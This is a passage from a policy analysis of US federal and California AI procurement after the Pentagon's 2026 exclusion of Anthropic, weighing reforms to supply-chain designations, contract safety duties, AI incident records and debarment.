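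California has also shown that it won't automatically follow a federal exclusion. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the March order's review of federal supply-chain designations as a way to separate state purchasing approvals from federal ones "if needed". Read literally, the State of California order covers only "new" designations, which leaves out the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic a few weeks earlier. That gap did not stop the state from announcing a deal on 29 June that gives state and local agencies Claude at half price, with training and technical support, according to *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026).

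The deal was legally easy because the Pentagon's exclusion covered only Pentagon purchases. California would face a harder choice if Congress attached an exclusion to federal grants, as it did when it barred recipients from spending grant money on certain Huawei equipment. The state could still buy from the vendor, but it would have to keep the product out of federally funded work or risk losing the money.

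States can also be stricter than the federal government. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds. Those bans protected the states' own data, so they raise fewer problems under *Gould* than a penalty for a developer's conduct elsewhere would. The federal override proposed in President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws would also exempt state procurement. A state that wants its AI safety standards to survive may therefore do better to put them in its contracts than in a general law.

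On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These would be regulations rather than purchasing conditions, so they would apply to companies whether or not they sell to the state. Most of the recommendations need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

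### Reform proposals in the United States

Five changes to federal practice come up repeatedly in the 2026 debate or follow from criticisms by judges, scholars and industry. Some would help an agency enforce safety, and others would mainly protect vendors from punishment.

| Proposal | Effect on safety enforcement | Protection from punishment | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit supply-chain designations of domestic companies | Small loss | Strong against that one tool | An act of Congress |
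| Protect openly disclosed usage restrictions | Little change | Strong, if courts can test the official reason | An act of Congress |
| Write safety duties into contracts | Strong | None; officials can use the same method to demand unrestricted use | Nothing new for a single contract |
| Add AI incidents to performance records | Moderate | Slight, if the record separates refusals from failures | A change to the FAR or to CPARS |
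| Make debarring officials independent | Moderate | Moderate, but only if it covers supply-chain exclusions | An act of Congress for real independence |

The annual defense policy bill is the most likely route for the first two. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill for fiscal 2027, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The full Senate still had to vote, and the two chambers had to agree on a text.

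#### Limits on designating domestic companies

Technology companies asked for restraint as soon as the Pentagon acted. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* quotes one industry group as saying that such designations are "typically reserved for entities that have been designated as foreign adversaries". In the same article, CCIA asked the Pentagon to "refine" its approach, which meant using its existing powers differently. Such a request is no longer enough because the D.C. Circuit held in September that section 4713 covers "any person", and Congress would have to change that wording.

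Congress could require the involvement of "an adversary", as section 3252 does. This would have protected Anthropic, but a blanket exemption for American companies would go too far, because a domestic vendor could have a foreign spy on its staff or secretly copy its customers' data for profit. A better limit would require covert or malicious interference. The Pentagon could then still exclude a dangerous American company, but not one that had merely been difficult in negotiations. Agencies would lose a quick way to remove a reckless developer's model, but they could still debar the developer or stop buying from it.

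#### Protection for disclosed restrictions

A more direct rule would prohibit agencies from debarring a vendor or excluding it from supply chains because of a usage restriction it openly disclosed. This would write much of Judge Henderson's dissent into law. An agency could still refuse to buy, or choose a vendor with fewer conditions, so officials would keep control of military operations. They would lose only the power to find a company dangerous because it disagreed with them over terms.

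To be fair to the buyer, the rule would need to require the vendor to disclose the restriction in writing before the award, have no hidden means of enforcing it, and help with the transition if the agency leaves. Anthropic appears to have met at least the first two conditions. A vendor that announced a new restriction during a war would not qualify, which answers the most persuasive part of the America First Policy Institute's argument about a private veto.

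Officials could evade the rule by giving another reason, such as the model's unpredictability. Courts would therefore have to ask whether the agency would have acted the same way without the restriction, much as they do in speech cases. The rule would also protect restrictions that its supporters dislike, such as a refusal by xAI to help with civil rights enforcement.

Daniel Castro has proposed that Congress set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This would remove much of the reason for the dispute, because a contract term allowing any lawful use would not allow a use that the law forbade. But the proposal would settle only the two uses that were disputed in 2026.

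#### Safety duties in contracts

Agencies can put a testing or reporting duty into a particular contract without a new law, and doing so would make several doubtful causes for debarment fairly clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector". Buyers could start from the model clauses for public purchases of AI that a group working with the European Commission published in 2025, which come in a fuller version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

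This proposal does more for enforcement than any other here, but it does nothing to prevent agencies from punishing vendors. An official can write "test every version for dangerous capabilities" and "permit every lawful use" into the same contract, and breaching either could lead to the same penalty. The two duties might conflict if a safety test showed that a model should refuse a use the agency was entitled to request, so a well-drafted contract would state which duty comes first.

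#### An AI incident field

CPARS could have a separate entry for AI incidents, listing the model and version as well as the company that holds the contract. A buyer could then find problems with a model even if the reporting agency had bought it through a reseller, and could see whether those problems occurred in a version still on sale. The entry would have to cover small orders too, or it would omit the cheapest subscriptions.

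Newsom's September order asked for advice on extending California's reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which would be a reasonable start on a definition of an incident. A model's refusal of a lawful request should be recorded separately or not at all. Otherwise a cautious vendor could collect more "incidents" than a careless one. The negative-only ratings that Congress considered in 2025 carried the same risk.

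Companies might report less if every report hurt their chances of another contract. The record could reduce this problem by treating late or false reporting as the failure and prompt reporting as evidence of good controls. But a buyer comparing two vendors would probably still prefer the one with an empty record, and might be rewarding it for having looked less hard for problems.

#### Independent debarring officials

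American debarring officials are usually experienced specialists, but they work for the agency whose leaders may want a particular result. Congress could move them to a separate office, or give contested cases to a panel, as PilieroMazza suggests for performance ratings. An independent official could more easily exclude a large supplier that the program office wanted to keep, or clear one that the agency head wanted to punish.

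Full independence may be impossible. The Supreme Court has grown more hostile to laws that stop a president from dismissing senior officials, so a World Bank-style board inside the executive branch might not survive a challenge. Short of full independence, Congress could forbid anyone negotiating with a company from writing the case against it, require superiors to put any communication about a case on the record, and require the deciding official to publish reasons.

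None of this would have helped Anthropic if Congress had applied it only to debarment, because Hegseth never used debarment. Making debarment fairer while leaving section 4713 unchanged could even push officials toward the supply-chain statutes. If Congress wants independent judgment in these disputes, it has to require it under those statutes too. It could, for example, let the Pentagon exclude a supplier immediately in an emergency but end the exclusion after 60 days unless someone outside the Pentagon's chain of command has reviewed the evidence and agreed.
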